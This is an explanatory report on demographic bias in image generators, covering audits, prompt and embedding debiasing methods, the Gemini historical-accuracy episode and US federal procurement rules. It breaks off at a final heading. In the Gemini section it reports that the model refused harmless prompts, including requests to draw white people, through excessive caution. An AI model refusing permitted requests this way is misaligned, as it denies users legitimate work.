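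The results for DALL·E 3 are hard to reconcile with other tests of the same generator. OpenAI found 86% men here, while its trial users in 2023 got mostly women. Among outside audits, one found mostly women among its CEOs, while another found almost no women in jobs that are gender-balanced in Finland. The tests used different prompts on different dates, and the rewriting step may also have differed. No single percentage describes DALL·E 3, and a test of it means little unless it reports exactly how the prompts reached the model.

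OpenAI's target has also changed. In 2022 it was the world's population. In 2023 the company acknowledged that its choices might not match the make-up of any specific region. In 2025 it said its data did not imply a single correct balance, but that it eventually wanted results closer to each user's location. That would be close to proportional depiction, with the user's country or region as the reference population. In the meantime, OpenAI said it would measure progress by entropy and the share of mixed prompts, and add more diverse examples to the later stages of training.

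OpenAI has not published those measures for its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, tests how often sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited pictures get through. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, does the same in more detail. Neither contains a demographic evaluation, and no later OpenAI image card appears to have one.

Evidence from outside OpenAI since then is discouraging but limited. Balestri found that more than 96% of the figures from GPT Image 1.5 appeared white, compared with 67% in OpenAI's test of 4o, although the prompts were different. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* describes an informal test from April 2026 in which ChatGPT drew a doctor and a CEO as white men and a nurse as a white woman. Even a generator that draws a fairly mixed range of people could easily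 produce a few pictures like these by chance.

### Google's figures for Imagen 3

Google published similar figures for Imagen 3 in 2024. The largest improvement was a sharp fall in the share of prompts whose pictures all showed one perceived gender. The share whose pictures all fell into one band of skin tone dropped from 26% to 20%, and the share limited to one of two age groups dropped from 36% to 26%.

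In a separate test, Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. The share of feminine figures rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3. The share of figures with one of the three lightest tones on the ten-step Monk scale fell from 71% to 59%, but the two darkest tones together reached only 0.3%. Of the feminine figures, 86% looked younger than 35, compared with 60% of the masculine ones.

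On these numbers, Imagen 3 mixed genders more often than 4o did a year later. Only 15% of Imagen 3's prompts produced pictures of a single gender, compared with 54% of 4o's. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different prompts and possibly different numbers of pictures per prompt. Imagen 3 is also an old model now.

The two companies' measures, entropy and the share of mixed prompts, don't show which group is in the majority. If nine in ten of the software engineers drawn are women, the entropy is 0.47, the same as when nine in ten are men.

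### Instructions that overshoot

That blind spot matters because overshooting is common. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators on five occupations: CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. The researchers requested ten pictures with a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten with an added instruction to depict one person, "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and avoid stereotypes. Human annotators labelled the pictures. The results for software engineers were as follows.

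| Generator | Women, plain prompt | Women, fairness prompt | White, plain prompt | White, fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagen 4 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 43% | 70% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Only FLUX ended up near an even split of men and women. Across all five occupations, 15 of the 25 combinations of generator and job showed a single gender with the plain prompt, eight all men and seven all women. With the fairness prompt, 13 did, and all 13 showed only women. The instruction sometimes also replaced one race with another. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo drew every nurse as white without the instruction and every nurse as Black with it.

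The samples are tiny. With ten pictures, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way, and some percentages must be based on fewer, because ten pictures can't produce shares such as 43% and 29%. Raza and colleagues also excluded people of other races from the percentages. Chance could easily explain a move from 40% to 22% women, as for FLUX's athletes, but not a move from 0 to 100%.

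The wording of the instruction may explain much of the overshoot. It calls for diversity "across the batch", but the team's published sample code requests one picture per call. If all the pictures came that way, the generator had no batch to vary. When the instruction is to avoid stereotypes in a single picture, the obvious response is to draw someone who breaks the stereotype, so ten separate calls will give ten similar counter-stereotypic pictures instead of the intended variety. A program that chose the traits at random before each call would avoid this.

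In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied system prompts. Many newer open generators use a language model to interpret the user's prompt, and the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to that model. The team wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures for each with eight generators. They used a vision model to label gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Their bias score runs from 0, when all groups have equal shares, to 1, so a generator that matched the workforce would score worse than one that showed all groups equally.

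The four generators with a language model scored worse on average than the four without one. Park and colleagues attribute part of this to the system prompts, which shifted supposedly neutral prompts towards one gender before image generation began. The system prompts had only a small effect on the finished pictures, however, so most of the skew must come from something else. Removing them lowered the average score from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. FLUX.1 Kontext also scored worse than SANA when GPT-4o was the judge, even though FLUX.1 Kontext has no language model.

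The paper's own method, FairPro, has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first considers which stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes instructions to vary only the traits the user left open. If the user asks for a female data engineer, for example, the instructions don't vary her gender. The paper compares several approaches on plain occupation prompts, where lower scores mean more equal shares.

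| Approach | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped, but the team's example changes "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which mentions no trait. This result therefore isn't evidence against inserting words such as "female" or "Black".

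FairPro did best, and it added only about 5% to the running time of Qwen-Image and 23% to that of SANA. But its scores remain much closer to 1 than to 0, and age barely changed. SANA's score on a standard measure of how closely pictures match their prompts also dropped a little, from 0.275 to 0.262, while Qwen-Image's stayed at 0.277. On a separate test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, neither generator lost more than 0.003.

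### Steering the numbers

A developer who can reach inside the generator doesn't need words at all. Sambandham and Schön work on the prompt's embedding instead. They take ten occupations and embed each one twice, once plainly and once with a trait word, for instance "doctor" and "female doctor". They subtract the plain embedding from the other and average the ten differences:

v = average of [E(female job) − E(job)]

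Here E is the text encoder, and v is a direction that stands for "female" in general. The same procedure gives directions for "male", for four racial groups and for the eight combinations, 14 in all. For each new picture, the program picks a direction at random from whatever distribution the developer has chosen and adds it to the prompt's embedding:

new embedding = E(nurse) + α · v

The number α sets the strength. As α increased, the pictured carpenters changed from men to women at about 0.75, and the nurses from women to men at about 1.5. Above 3, the occupation began to disappear from the pictures.

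They then tested the method on four jobs they had not used to calculate the directions, with 100 pictures of each and a strength of 1.25. Coherence in the table is the average probability that the person has the job in the prompt, as estimated by three models that answer questions about images. The figures are for FLUX.1-dev, before and after steering both gender and race.

| Job | Gender entropy | Race entropy | Coherence |
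|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

The gender split is almost even for three of the jobs, and the pictures still look like the job. This is much better than the results from fairness prompts, probably because the traits are picked at random and the generator only has to draw them. Nurses are the exception, with an entropy of 0.68, or a split of about 82 to 18, well short of the intended even split. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, flight attendants reached only 0.53, or about 88 to 12. A developer who wants a particular share would have to check each job and adjust the strength.

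Balancing one trait can also make another less varied. When Sambandham and Schön steered gender alone, FLUX's nurses came close to an even split, at 0.95, but the racial entropy of its firefighters fell from 0.17 to 0.08. Their method did better overall than two other ways of changing the generator's internal numbers. They did not compare it with inserting random trait words into the prompt, so it isn't clear how much the more complex method gains.

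The method has a serious weakness with groups, because the added direction applies to the whole scene. When the prompt is "a group of nurses", the generator pushes everyone toward the same race and gender. The totals look balanced over many pictures, but one picture shows only Black women and the next only white men.

In a paper from October 2026, Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, steer each person separately. The generator starts removing noise as usual. Partway through, a small detector reads the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch of the picture relates to every other patch, and outlines each person. The researchers trained this detector on 1,440 generated scenes of two to five people. The program then gives each person a gender and race at random and works out how the picture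 would change if the whole scene had those traits. It applies that change only inside the person's outline:

final step = ordinary step + λ · Σ (stepᵢ − ordinary step) × maskᵢ

Here stepᵢ is the network's estimate with person i's traits added to the prompt, maskᵢ is that person's outline, and λ sets the overall strength. After a fixed number of steps, the generator finishes the picture normally.

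Sambandham and Schön report that their newer method produces a wide mix of people within each picture on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with image quality near that of the unsteered generator. With their earlier method, the people in a picture were less varied than with no steering. The newer method takes more computing time because the network has to run once more for every person at each steered step. A scene with four people needs five runs at each of those steps instead of one.

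### Training on more varied examples

Fine-tuning builds the mix into the model itself. A developer collects or generates pictures of software developers in the chosen proportions, captions them, and continues training until the model produces that mix for the plain phrase "a software developer". This training often changes only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation than changing the whole model. If the captions mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, as web captions do, the model can learn to draw women for "a female software developer" but still draw men for the plain phrase.

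Correcting the model itself leaves the user's prompt unchanged, which avoids unrequested additions such as a Filipino man in a picture of potatoes. The correction also remains when people download the model and run it without the company's system prompt. But jobs left out of the examples used for the correction may not change. Even a successful correction can weaken in use. Kim and colleagues found that stronger guidance pushes corrected models back towards the majority group.

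Changes to training data that are unrelated to occupations can also shift the mix of people a model draws. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of its training data and found that this removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters and used narrower ones for the most explicit material. OpenAI says this reduced the model's bias against drawing women, but it doesn't give a figure.

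## Why did varying the people produce false history, and can that be avoided?

Varying gender and race suits a prompt such as "a software developer", because people of any gender or race can write software. It produces inaccurate pictures when the prompt names people whose gender or race is known. Google's chatbot Gemini made that mistake publicly in February 2024, and a US executive order later cited pictures like Gemini's as evidence against "woke AI".

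### What Gemini drew

At the start of February 2024, Google let Gemini generate pictures, including pictures of people, with its image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically false pictures. According to Michigan Public (2025), a public radio station, Gemini drew US founding fathers as Black and Asian men and Vikings as ethnically diverse. Gizmodo (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and an apparent refusal to draw white people.

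Critics called Google "woke", and Elon Musk accused it of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror (2024). On February 22 Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, even ordinary ones such as someone walking a dog.

A day later Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Google's search and advertising businesses, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the model's training or both.

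He promised extensive testing before the feature came back. Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again about six months later, at the end of August 2024, when it moved Gemini to Imagen 3. Paying subscribers who wrote in English got access first.

### Which traits does a prompt leave open?

Google already had roughly the right rule. In Raghavan's account, a request for football players should produce a range of people, while "a Black teacher in a classroom" or people in a particular historical setting should look the way the prompt implies. But Gemini varied people without reliably distinguishing between these two kinds of prompt.

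That check is harder than sorting prompts into two piles, because a prompt can settle one trait and leave another open.

| Prompt | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Nothing about gender or race | Gender, race and most of the age range |
| "a Black teacher in a classroom" | Race, because the user stated it | Gender and age |
| "the founding fathers" | Gender and race, because the men are known | Pose, setting, which of them to show |
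| "a pope" | Gender, because every pope has been a man | Age, and race if the pope is imaginary |
| "a 1950s surgeon" | Nothing for certain, but a man is much more likely | Gender, race and country, at unequal odds |
| "a stereotypical Indian person" | Nationality, and a wish for a stereotype | Gender, age and which stereotype |

A picture that shows one of the founding fathers as a woman is false, and anyone who knows the history can see that. A picture of a woman as a 1950s surgeon isn't false, since some surgeons then were women. But a generator that drew half of its 1950s surgeons as women would give a misleading idea of the decade, and only someone who looked at many pictures would notice.

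Leaving the default alone doesn't solve the surgeon's case, because the prompt names no country and the default, a white man, is a poor guess for a surgeon in 1950s Delhi. A system could look up who practised surgery in the most likely country at the time and choose traits at random in those proportions, or it could ask the user. It would still have to guess why the user wants the picture. Someone illustrating a hospital's history probably wants a typical surgeon, while a novelist whose heroine is a surgeon in 1955 will probably mention that she is a woman.

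The prompt "a stereotypical Indian person" is difficult for another reason. Changing the person's race would contradict the request. But the user hasn't asked for a man, so a generator that drew the same man in a turban every time would follow a stereotype more narrowly than the prompt requires.

Users should still be able to ask for unhistorical images. If someone requests a Black founding father, perhaps to advertise a play, the requested trait should take priority over the historical record. OpenAI expects its own generator to draw the traits a user specifies even when the result is historically inaccurate.

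### Was the aim wrong, or only the execution?

Gemini's defenders can point out that the aim was reasonable, since earlier generators drew white men for most well-paid jobs and Google has users all over the world. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some observers saw a good-faith but imperfect attempt to show variety. On this view, Google needed a better check on the prompt and had no reason to stop varying people.

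The race of the founding fathers is a matter of fact, so saying that critics simply disliked what they saw is a weaker defence. Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Michigan Public that people often blame a model when a chatbot doesn't share their viewpoint. That may be true of many complaints about chatbots' opinions.

The refusals are the critics' best evidence. A missing check for historical context explains the inaccurate Vikings, but it doesn't explain why Gemini declined to draw white people when a prompt asked for them. Raghavan attributed the refusals to excessive caution and denied that Google meant to exclude any group. Even if he was right on both points, the treatment could still have been unequal, because a filter for racist requests might be triggered by "white people" more often than by other groups without anyone intending it. Nobody seems to have counted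 how often Gemini refused each group before the pause, so the size of the difference is unknown.

People who share Google's aim also have reasons to object to these pictures. Showing Black people as Nazi soldiers places members of a persecuted group among the persecutors. Showing the founding fathers as racially mixed hides that Black people had no say in founding the country. OpenAI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their video generator, Sora, writing that "overcorrections can be equally harmful", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

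### Measuring false history

In March 2025 OpenAI published a test for this fault. It used prompts that don't state anyone's race or gender but, in OpenAI's view, have only one right answer, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". Pictures from DALL·E 3 matched the expected traits 92% of the time, and those from 4o image generation 97%. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning so easy that it can't distinguish better models from worse ones. But it did not publish the number of prompts. If there were 30, the five-point gap would amount to one or two of them. OpenAI has reported no such test for the image models it released in 2026.

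Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *MMDT*, a set of safety tests for models that handle images, and called the fault "overkill fairness". They listed 46 historical groups made up of only one race or gender, including the founding fathers, US plantation owners of the early 19th century, and the Combahee River Collective, an organisation of Black women. They asked eight generators for the faces of each group, using two or three wordings, and labelled the results with a classifier called FairFace. The share of wrong pictures ranged from 44.9% for DALL·E 3 to 63.6% for Amazon's Nova Canvas.

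Xu and colleagues conclude that the generators sacrifice accuracy in pursuit of fairness, but their own results make that unlikely. Stable Diffusion XL got 51.0% wrong and FLUX 56.1%, and neither has a built-in step that varies people. On ordinary prompts, FLUX had the most lopsided output of the eight generators. DALL·E 3, whose prompts OpenAI normally rewrites for variety, made the fewest errors. The score counts every mismatch, whatever caused it. "Overkill fairness" therefore includes correct faces that FairFace misreads, as well as a white woman drawn as a member of the Combahee River Collective, although the generator more likely drew her by default.

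The two tests also give different results for DALL·E 3, which is right 92% of the time in one and 55% in the other. Different prompts and scoring could explain the gap, but OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret because the company has not published its prompts.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 with and without a diversity instruction to isolate its effect. They used GPT-4o to propose historical events and the kinds of people who took part, then to label the participants' race or gender from Wikipedia passages. This gave 600 entries on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

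The basic prompt asked for the faces of representative participants in an event. One version added that they should come "from diverse gender / racial groups". Another asked for a picture "if all individuals can be" a participant irrespective of skin colour or race. FairFace then labelled every face, and the researchers checked, for each of seven racial groups, whether the picture correctly included it or left it out:

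accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

The table gives DALL·E 3's results on race, averaged over the two instructions. The last column converts the paper's diversity score into the number of racial groups shown beyond those actually involved.

| Method | Accuracy | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 |
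| Instruction plus "think step by step" | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Instruction plus facts recalled by GPT-4o | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The instruction made DALL·E 3 less accurate by about eight points. Stable Diffusion 2 lost only four, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely. (The race figures are safer than those for gender, where one row of results is identical for both generators and looks like a copying error.)

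Most of the errors occurred even without the instruction to diversify. DALL·E 3 got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong in each picture without the instruction, and 3.0 with it. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting can't be the main reason for the earlier errors, because Stable Diffusion 2 started from almost the same accuracy, 63.7%. Some of the errors probably come from FairFace, since misclassifying one face in a crowd adds a group that the generator didn't draw.

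### Supplying the facts first

Wan and colleagues propose a fix, shown in the last two rows of the table. Before DALL·E 3 draws anything, a language model describes who took part in the event, using either its training or Wikipedia passages, and those facts go into the prompt alongside the diversity instruction. When the language model used Wikipedia, the pictures were more accurate than those made without a diversity instruction.

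Facts from GPT-4o's memory were less useful. They worked clearly better than telling the model to think step by step for gender, but no better for race. A model told only to think step by step could work out that only men took part in an event and still plan a more diverse image, because the prompt still included the instruction to diversify. Supplying facts works better when the prompt also makes clear that they take priority over that instruction.

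Looking things up takes extra time and computing, but some products now do it. For example, the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web while preparing a picture. OpenAI hasn't reported whether this reduces historical errors.

The language model also has to recognise which facts matter. Xu and colleagues showed several models pairs of portraits, one historically accurate and one with people of other races or genders, and asked which was accurate. GPT-4o chose the wrong one about 15% of the time, and several open models did no better than chance. One of them, CogVLM, chose a diverse portrait of the "fathers of classical music" because it reflected the music's "global influence". These models are old, and newer ones should make fewer of these mistakes.

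The evidence suggests that a generator can vary people without falsifying history. 4o made fewer errors than DALL·E 3 on OpenAI's historical test and also drew a more varied mix of people for open prompts.

### Ordinary jobs have no answer key

All these tests need a list of right answers, so they leave out open-ended prompts such as "a doctor" or "a software developer". A generator that drew only white men would do well on the founding fathers and plantation owners, so it could pass a test made mostly of such groups without ever drawing a woman as a software developer.

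Wan and colleagues' test includes events with mixed participants, but it scores which groups appear, not how many people from each. A group that made up one in a hundred participants counts as much as the majority. A picture of four people can therefore lose marks for leaving that group out, even though a random sample of four participants usually wouldn't include it.

A language model can look up women's share of software developers, but the company still has to decide whether its images should match that share.

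A company that worries about another Gemini episode also has a reason to treat too many prompts as closed. One screenshot of wrongly varied founding fathers is enough to embarrass the company, but if the system wrongly treats "a software developer" as closed and always draws a man, each picture looks fine and only an audit reveals the pattern. This incentive might help explain why a later Google model drew almost only white people for open prompts in Balestri's audit. No published evidence connects that result to the 2024 episode, and training data could explain it just as well.

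### From the pictures to federal contracts

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening section attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion", in which it includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings in pictures. The second is "another" model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order names neither model, but Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported the second complaint about Gemini too, so both examples may describe one product.

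The order begins with pictures, but its binding rules are about text. They apply to large language models, which the order defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Any such model that a federal agency buys must follow two principles, while private customers can buy any model. The truth-seeking principle requires truthful answers to requests for factual information and gives priority to historical accuracy. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

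On December 11, 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. For language models, agencies must ask sellers for documents such as a usage policy and a model card, and put the two principles into new contracts. For image, voice and multimodal tools, they need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that also generates images, because its language model falls under the full rules and may also write the prompts that decide who appears in the pictures.

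The principles are also easier to apply to the founding fathers than to a software developer. A request for a picture of a developer doesn't obviously seek factual information, so the truth-seeking principle may not apply. A hidden instruction to draw more women could breach the neutrality principle. But the order lets sellers satisfy that principle by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents, so a company that published its instruction could fairly argue that it complies. Neither the order nor Vought's guidance specifies what share of pictured developers should be women.

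Individual agencies can go further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, extends the requirements to any other AI model the department chooses. It also requires sellers to submit plans for testing and reducing bias. An image generator could therefore be subject to the full rules at one agency but not at another.

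An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, objects that Vought exempts existing contracts and lets sellers evaluate their own models. The first objection is overstated, because Vought tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The second is harder to answer, because a seller's own bias test can omit whatever the seller would rather not measure. OpenAI's recent reports on its image models already omit the test of historical accuracy.

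Federal agencies were still adopting the rules in late 2026. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies objecting to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The disputed parts included the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The agency issued a version for new contracts on October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave its effective date as October 19. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on October 23 that the Pentagon had issued its own guidance on the two principles. Vought's memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

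## Can a generator hide the traits or leave the choice to the user?

A company that doesn't want to decide who appears in a picture of a software developer could have its generator draw a figure whose gender and race nobody can tell, or it could let the user choose. Hiding the traits is difficult because viewers tend to see a man even in figures meant to be neutral. Letting the user choose works only if the generator draws what the user asks for.

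### Figures without a gender or race

A trait left out of the prompt can still show in the picture. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" leaned male and were least similar to its pictures of people with a nonbinary gender. To hide a trait, the generator has to obscure it in the picture itself. It could draw the developer as a silhouette, from behind, as a pair of hands on a keyboard, as a cartoon or robot, or with an ambiguous face. Some of these hide less than others, since hands show skin tone and a figure seen from behind usually has visible hair.

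Twitter ran into this problem in 2017, when it replaced the egg that stood in for a missing profile photo with a plain human outline. The company decided that a round head "still seemed masculine", although nothing in the design indicated a man, according to PinkNews' *Twitter introduces 'gender-neutral' default profile picture to fight trolls* (2017). So it made the head more oblong and the shoulders narrower, as WGBH's *Twitter drops its egg the unintended avatar of harassment* (2017) reported. This was the designers' impression, but experiments on faces support it.

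Wardle and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female*, studied the faces that people see by accident in objects. These faces have no sex, and participants could call them neutral, but 90% of the images had an average rating on the male side and only 9% on the female side, according to ScienceAlert. People might well see a robot with a simple face as male too. Blending male and female faces doesn't produce a neutral result either. In *Male or Female?*, participants rated two thirds of the computer-blended images as more male than female. The researchers caution that the original female faces may not have had distinctive enough feminine features, and that the blending may have worked less well on the male faces than on the female ones.

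Race is also hard to hide. The standard yellow emoji is supposed to stand for anyone, and users can choose one of five skin tones instead. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021), in *Black or White but Never Neutral*, showed social media posts to 488 Black and white people in London and asked about the writer's ethnicity. Both groups thought a writer who used a yellow emoji was more likely to be white, and the effect was stronger among white participants. Although the experiment covered only two ethnic groups and asked about the person using the emoji, not a person in a picture, it shows that a colour no human has can still suggest a race.

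None of these experiments used pictures of people at work. Viewers have expectations about who does a job, so they may assume that an obscured software developer is a man and an obscured nurse is a woman. No published study seems to have tested this with generated images. If viewers do fill in the stereotype, obfuscation would prevent auditors from counting the traits, but viewers would still picture the stereotypical worker.

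### What a hidden figure costs

Of the ways to hide traits, cartoons have come closest to use in a mass-market product. When Apple launched Image Playground, its image generator for phones and computers, the app drew faces only in cartoon styles. iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* (2025) describes this as a way to minimise bias. But a cartoon face still has skin and hair, and the machine learning scientist Jochem Gietema found that the app had trouble depicting both correctly.

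Apple has since dropped the restriction. *Bring Your Ideas to Life*, the app's App Store page, now advertises pictures "in pretty much any style", including photorealistic ones. Apple hasn't said that users demanded realistic people, but they might have good reason to. A hospital that needs a portrait of a surgeon for a brochure can't use a silhouette, and a novelist can't use a robot to depict a human heroine.

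No study appears to have directly tested how users like images that obscure people in response to a job prompt. The closest evidence comes from research on photo privacy. In *Blur vs. Block*, 53 participants looked at photos in which the researchers had blurred people, covered them with a block or left them visible. The block hid people's identities best, but participants disliked it most. The comparison with image generation is loose, because covering a face in a photo spoils an existing picture, while a generator can compose a scene around a figure seen from behind.

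Hiding traits makes the most sense when the person is incidental. For example, in an article about typing injuries, a pair of hands may be a better illustration than a face.

### Asking the user

When a user requests a picture of "a software developer", a chatbot could ask whom to draw. Asking fits the request better than any target distribution, because the user may already have someone in mind. But it delays every picture by one message, and when a program sends hundreds of prompts automatically, there may be nobody to answer. The company also still has to decide whom to draw when the user says "anyone".

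The system also has to select which trait to ask about. Gender is the obvious one for a nurse, but race, age, body shape or disability could matter just as much, and asking about all of them would burden the user with questions. Guessing the relevant trait is difficult. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical, and scored the results from 0 to 100 for both low bias and fit to the original prompt. The rewriting lowered the score slightly, from 27.4 to 26.6, when the model had to infer the stereotype from the prompt. The score rose to 36.0 when the researchers specified which stereotype each prompt evoked.

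A menu lets the user choose traits without a conversation. In December 2024 Image Playground offered one called Appearance, which Snell (2024) describes in *Appearance*. The user picks one of five skin tones and then one of three sets of sample faces. The sets have no labels, but one contains mostly women, another men and the third a mixture. Each new picture can still show someone quite different. Within a single set, Snell found young women, older women, young men and people of various racial groups. Genmoji, the companion tool for making custom emoji, is more explicit and offers female, male and non-gender-specific templates.

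The app also keeps the last appearance chosen until the user edits it. That saves time, but it creates a new default. Someone who picks a light skin tone for a self-portrait and later asks for a software developer gets a light-skinned developer, unless they remember to change the setting. Some users may never find the menu. Snell, who writes about Apple products, didn't realise what the menu was for and first told his readers that the app couldn't draw generic people at all.

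It isn't clear whether the menu still exists. Apple's guide for macOS 27, *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, doesn't mention Appearance. It tells users to describe a person in words or add someone from their photo library. If the description and the photo conflict, the app follows the photo.

### Letting the user set a target

Someone who needs one picture can name the person's traits, but someone who needs 100 pictures of doctors for a textbook might prefer to specify the proportions. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, proposed a method for Stable Diffusion that lets users specify the mix of races and genders. They also wanted more variety within each group, because the model drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes. Without that variety, a user who requests 10%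 Middle Eastern doctors could get ten pictures of what looks like the same man.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, developed a version that works with any generator that accepts text, which they call target-based prompting. It has four steps:

1. The user chooses a goal, such as equal shares, the real shares in the United States or the world, or a custom mix.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in the tests, lists the relevant groups and their shares, with sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
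3. The language model writes one prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
4. The program divides the pictures among the prompts, giving group i about qᵢ × N of them, where qᵢ is its target share and N the total number of pictures.

In their example, the language model gives the share of doctors as 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other", with a confidence of 0.82. For 100 pictures, the program would request 55 white, 20 Asian, 6 Black and 19 "Other" doctors. The last group is a problem because "Other" doesn't specify whom to draw.

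Small sets are also a problem, because the same rounding can leave out Black doctors entirely. A set of four pictures would always show two white doctors, one Asian doctor and one "Other", however often the user repeated the request. If each person were chosen at random instead, about 21% of sets would include at least one Black doctor.

If the language model has no reliable figures for a prompt, such as "a smiling person" or "a person suspected of a crime", the program aims for equal shares of six skin tones unless the user sets a different target. Nizam and Davis chose not to use arrest records for the crime prompt.

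They tested the method on 30 occupations, with 50 pictures of each for every setting. Software measured the skin tone of each face and sorted it as light, medium or dark. The error score is

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the share of pictures with skin tone i and qᵢ is one third. A perfectly even split scores 0, and a set in which everyone has the same skin tone scores 0.67. The table gives the results for Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for photorealism, and compares target-based prompting with three earlier methods. EntiGen adds fixed wording to the prompt, ITI-GEN learns new embeddings from reference photos, and Fair Diffusion steers the generator while it removes noise.

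| Method | High-status jobs | Middle-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

Without any intervention, fewer than 2% of the people in high-status jobs such as doctor and CEO had dark skin. When the goal was equal shares, 30% did. EntiGen overshot, giving dark skin to 78% of people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status ones. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the generator responds more strongly to the words for it. Target-based prompting limits the overshoot by fixing in advance how many pictures each group gets.

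The results are good, but they don't quite show that the pictures met the user's target. For occupations, the targets were shares of racial groups, while the software measured skin tone, which doesn't match race one to one. Nizam and Davis refuse to read race from a face, so an even split of skin tones is only a side effect of the target. They also never tested plain proportional depiction, since their middle setting lies halfway between the real shares and equal shares. The generators were old, gender appeared only in a few sample pictures, and no users took part. If the language model supplied a wrong statistic, the pictures would reflect it, though the program records the sources so that someone can check them.

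A tool that lets users set any demographic target also lets them exclude a group. When the researchers set the target at 80% Black, 43 of 50 pictures showed people with the darkest skin tone. A user could just as easily ask for no Black doctors, a risk Nizam and Davis acknowledge.

### Does the generator draw what the user asks for?

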